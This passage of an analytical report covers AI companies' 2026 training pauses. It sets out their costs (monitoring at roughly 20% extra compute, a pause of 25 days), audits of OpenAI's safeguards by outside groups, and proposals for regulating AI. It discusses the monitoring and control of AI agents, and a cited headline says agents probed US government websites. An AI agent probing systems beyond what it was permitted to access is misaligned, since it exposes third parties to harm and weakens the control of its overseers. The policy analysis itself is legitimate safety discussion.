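Anthropic adopted this restraint without an emergency, and its policy no longer required it to pause unless it had a significant lead. It may have thought that it had such a lead, or that six weeks would do little harm. The restraint again applied to building a more capable model, and existing agents were free to continue. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would go on and make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. If that research recovered a third of the six weeks, the real delay would be four weeks.

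Amodei thinks responsible practices can spread from one company to another. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this approach but warns that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that a company in second place could set a good example just as well.

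### What the restraint cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November that its safety requirements slowed the release of models. It published few figures. The clearest is its estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being watched. At that rate, a company that has a fixed number of computers and monitors everything they run would get about 83% (100/120) of the work it got before.

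That is a restraint cost of 1.2, compared with a cost of 4.3 for relying on an oracle in the earlier example of AI-reviewed software. The numbers come from very different sources, but they may help explain why a company under pressure would rather pay for automated monitoring of its agents than give them up.

The companies also lost little time. If all of OpenAI's frontier work had stopped during both the two-week pause and the 11-day pause, it would have lost 25 days. That is slightly shorter than the smallest lead in Bostrom's list of twentieth-century technology races, where leads range from one month to 60 months. Anthropic's six weeks were longer than the smallest lead but shorter than all the others. The 25 days exclude the longer delays to projects that waited for new security, and the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was still citing in November as a model it had held back.

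OpenAI's rivals kept going, a contrast PYMNTS drew in August in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. But companies train such models over months, so these launches can't have been a response to an 11-day pause. OpenAI was also releasing models, including GPT-6 Sol and a cheaper model, Luna, in the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

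OpenAI's revenue apparently rose. The Business Times reported a figure of just over $40 billion in mid-August, and on 29 September Axios cited unnamed sources for annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. Both figures are uncertain, and they don't establish that the pauses were harmless, because customers were paying for models that OpenAI had finished before the September pause. Any loss of revenue or market share would appear later, when a delayed model had to compete with a rival's newer one. Even then, the loss would be hard to attribute to the pauses, because prices, new products and publicity about the incidents all changed in the same months.

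Anthropic's finances are also hard to interpret. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, but the buyers didn't yet know about its six-week delay, which it announced 11 days later. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to keep to its mission. In thezvi's view, the company sometimes makes near-term sacrifices, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

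### Rules since the pauses

The companies set their own restrictions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning. It describes a full safety case, of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a goal. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and another before public release. The company's own safety group may review those decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

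Outsiders played a smaller part. In October, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but they had not verified this.

The American government showed little interest in making anyone slow down. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump agreed with President Xi of China in September to share information about AI dangers, but said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.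 Neither arrangement, as reported, limits what an AI may do without a person's approval.

Two months later, Amodei was still asking for a federal law, arguing that only a law could make every company comply. He wanted companies to assess the risks before each new round of training, before using a model internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could forbid the release of any that were too dangerous. The rule on internal use would matter most for concentration of power, because a ban on release alone would still let a company keep its best agents for itself.

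A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. An oracle-only rule restricts what an AI can do on its own but not how intelligent it can be. OpenAI's proposal would limit intelligence instead, so a company could keep its agents below the limit, but an oracle above it would be illegal.
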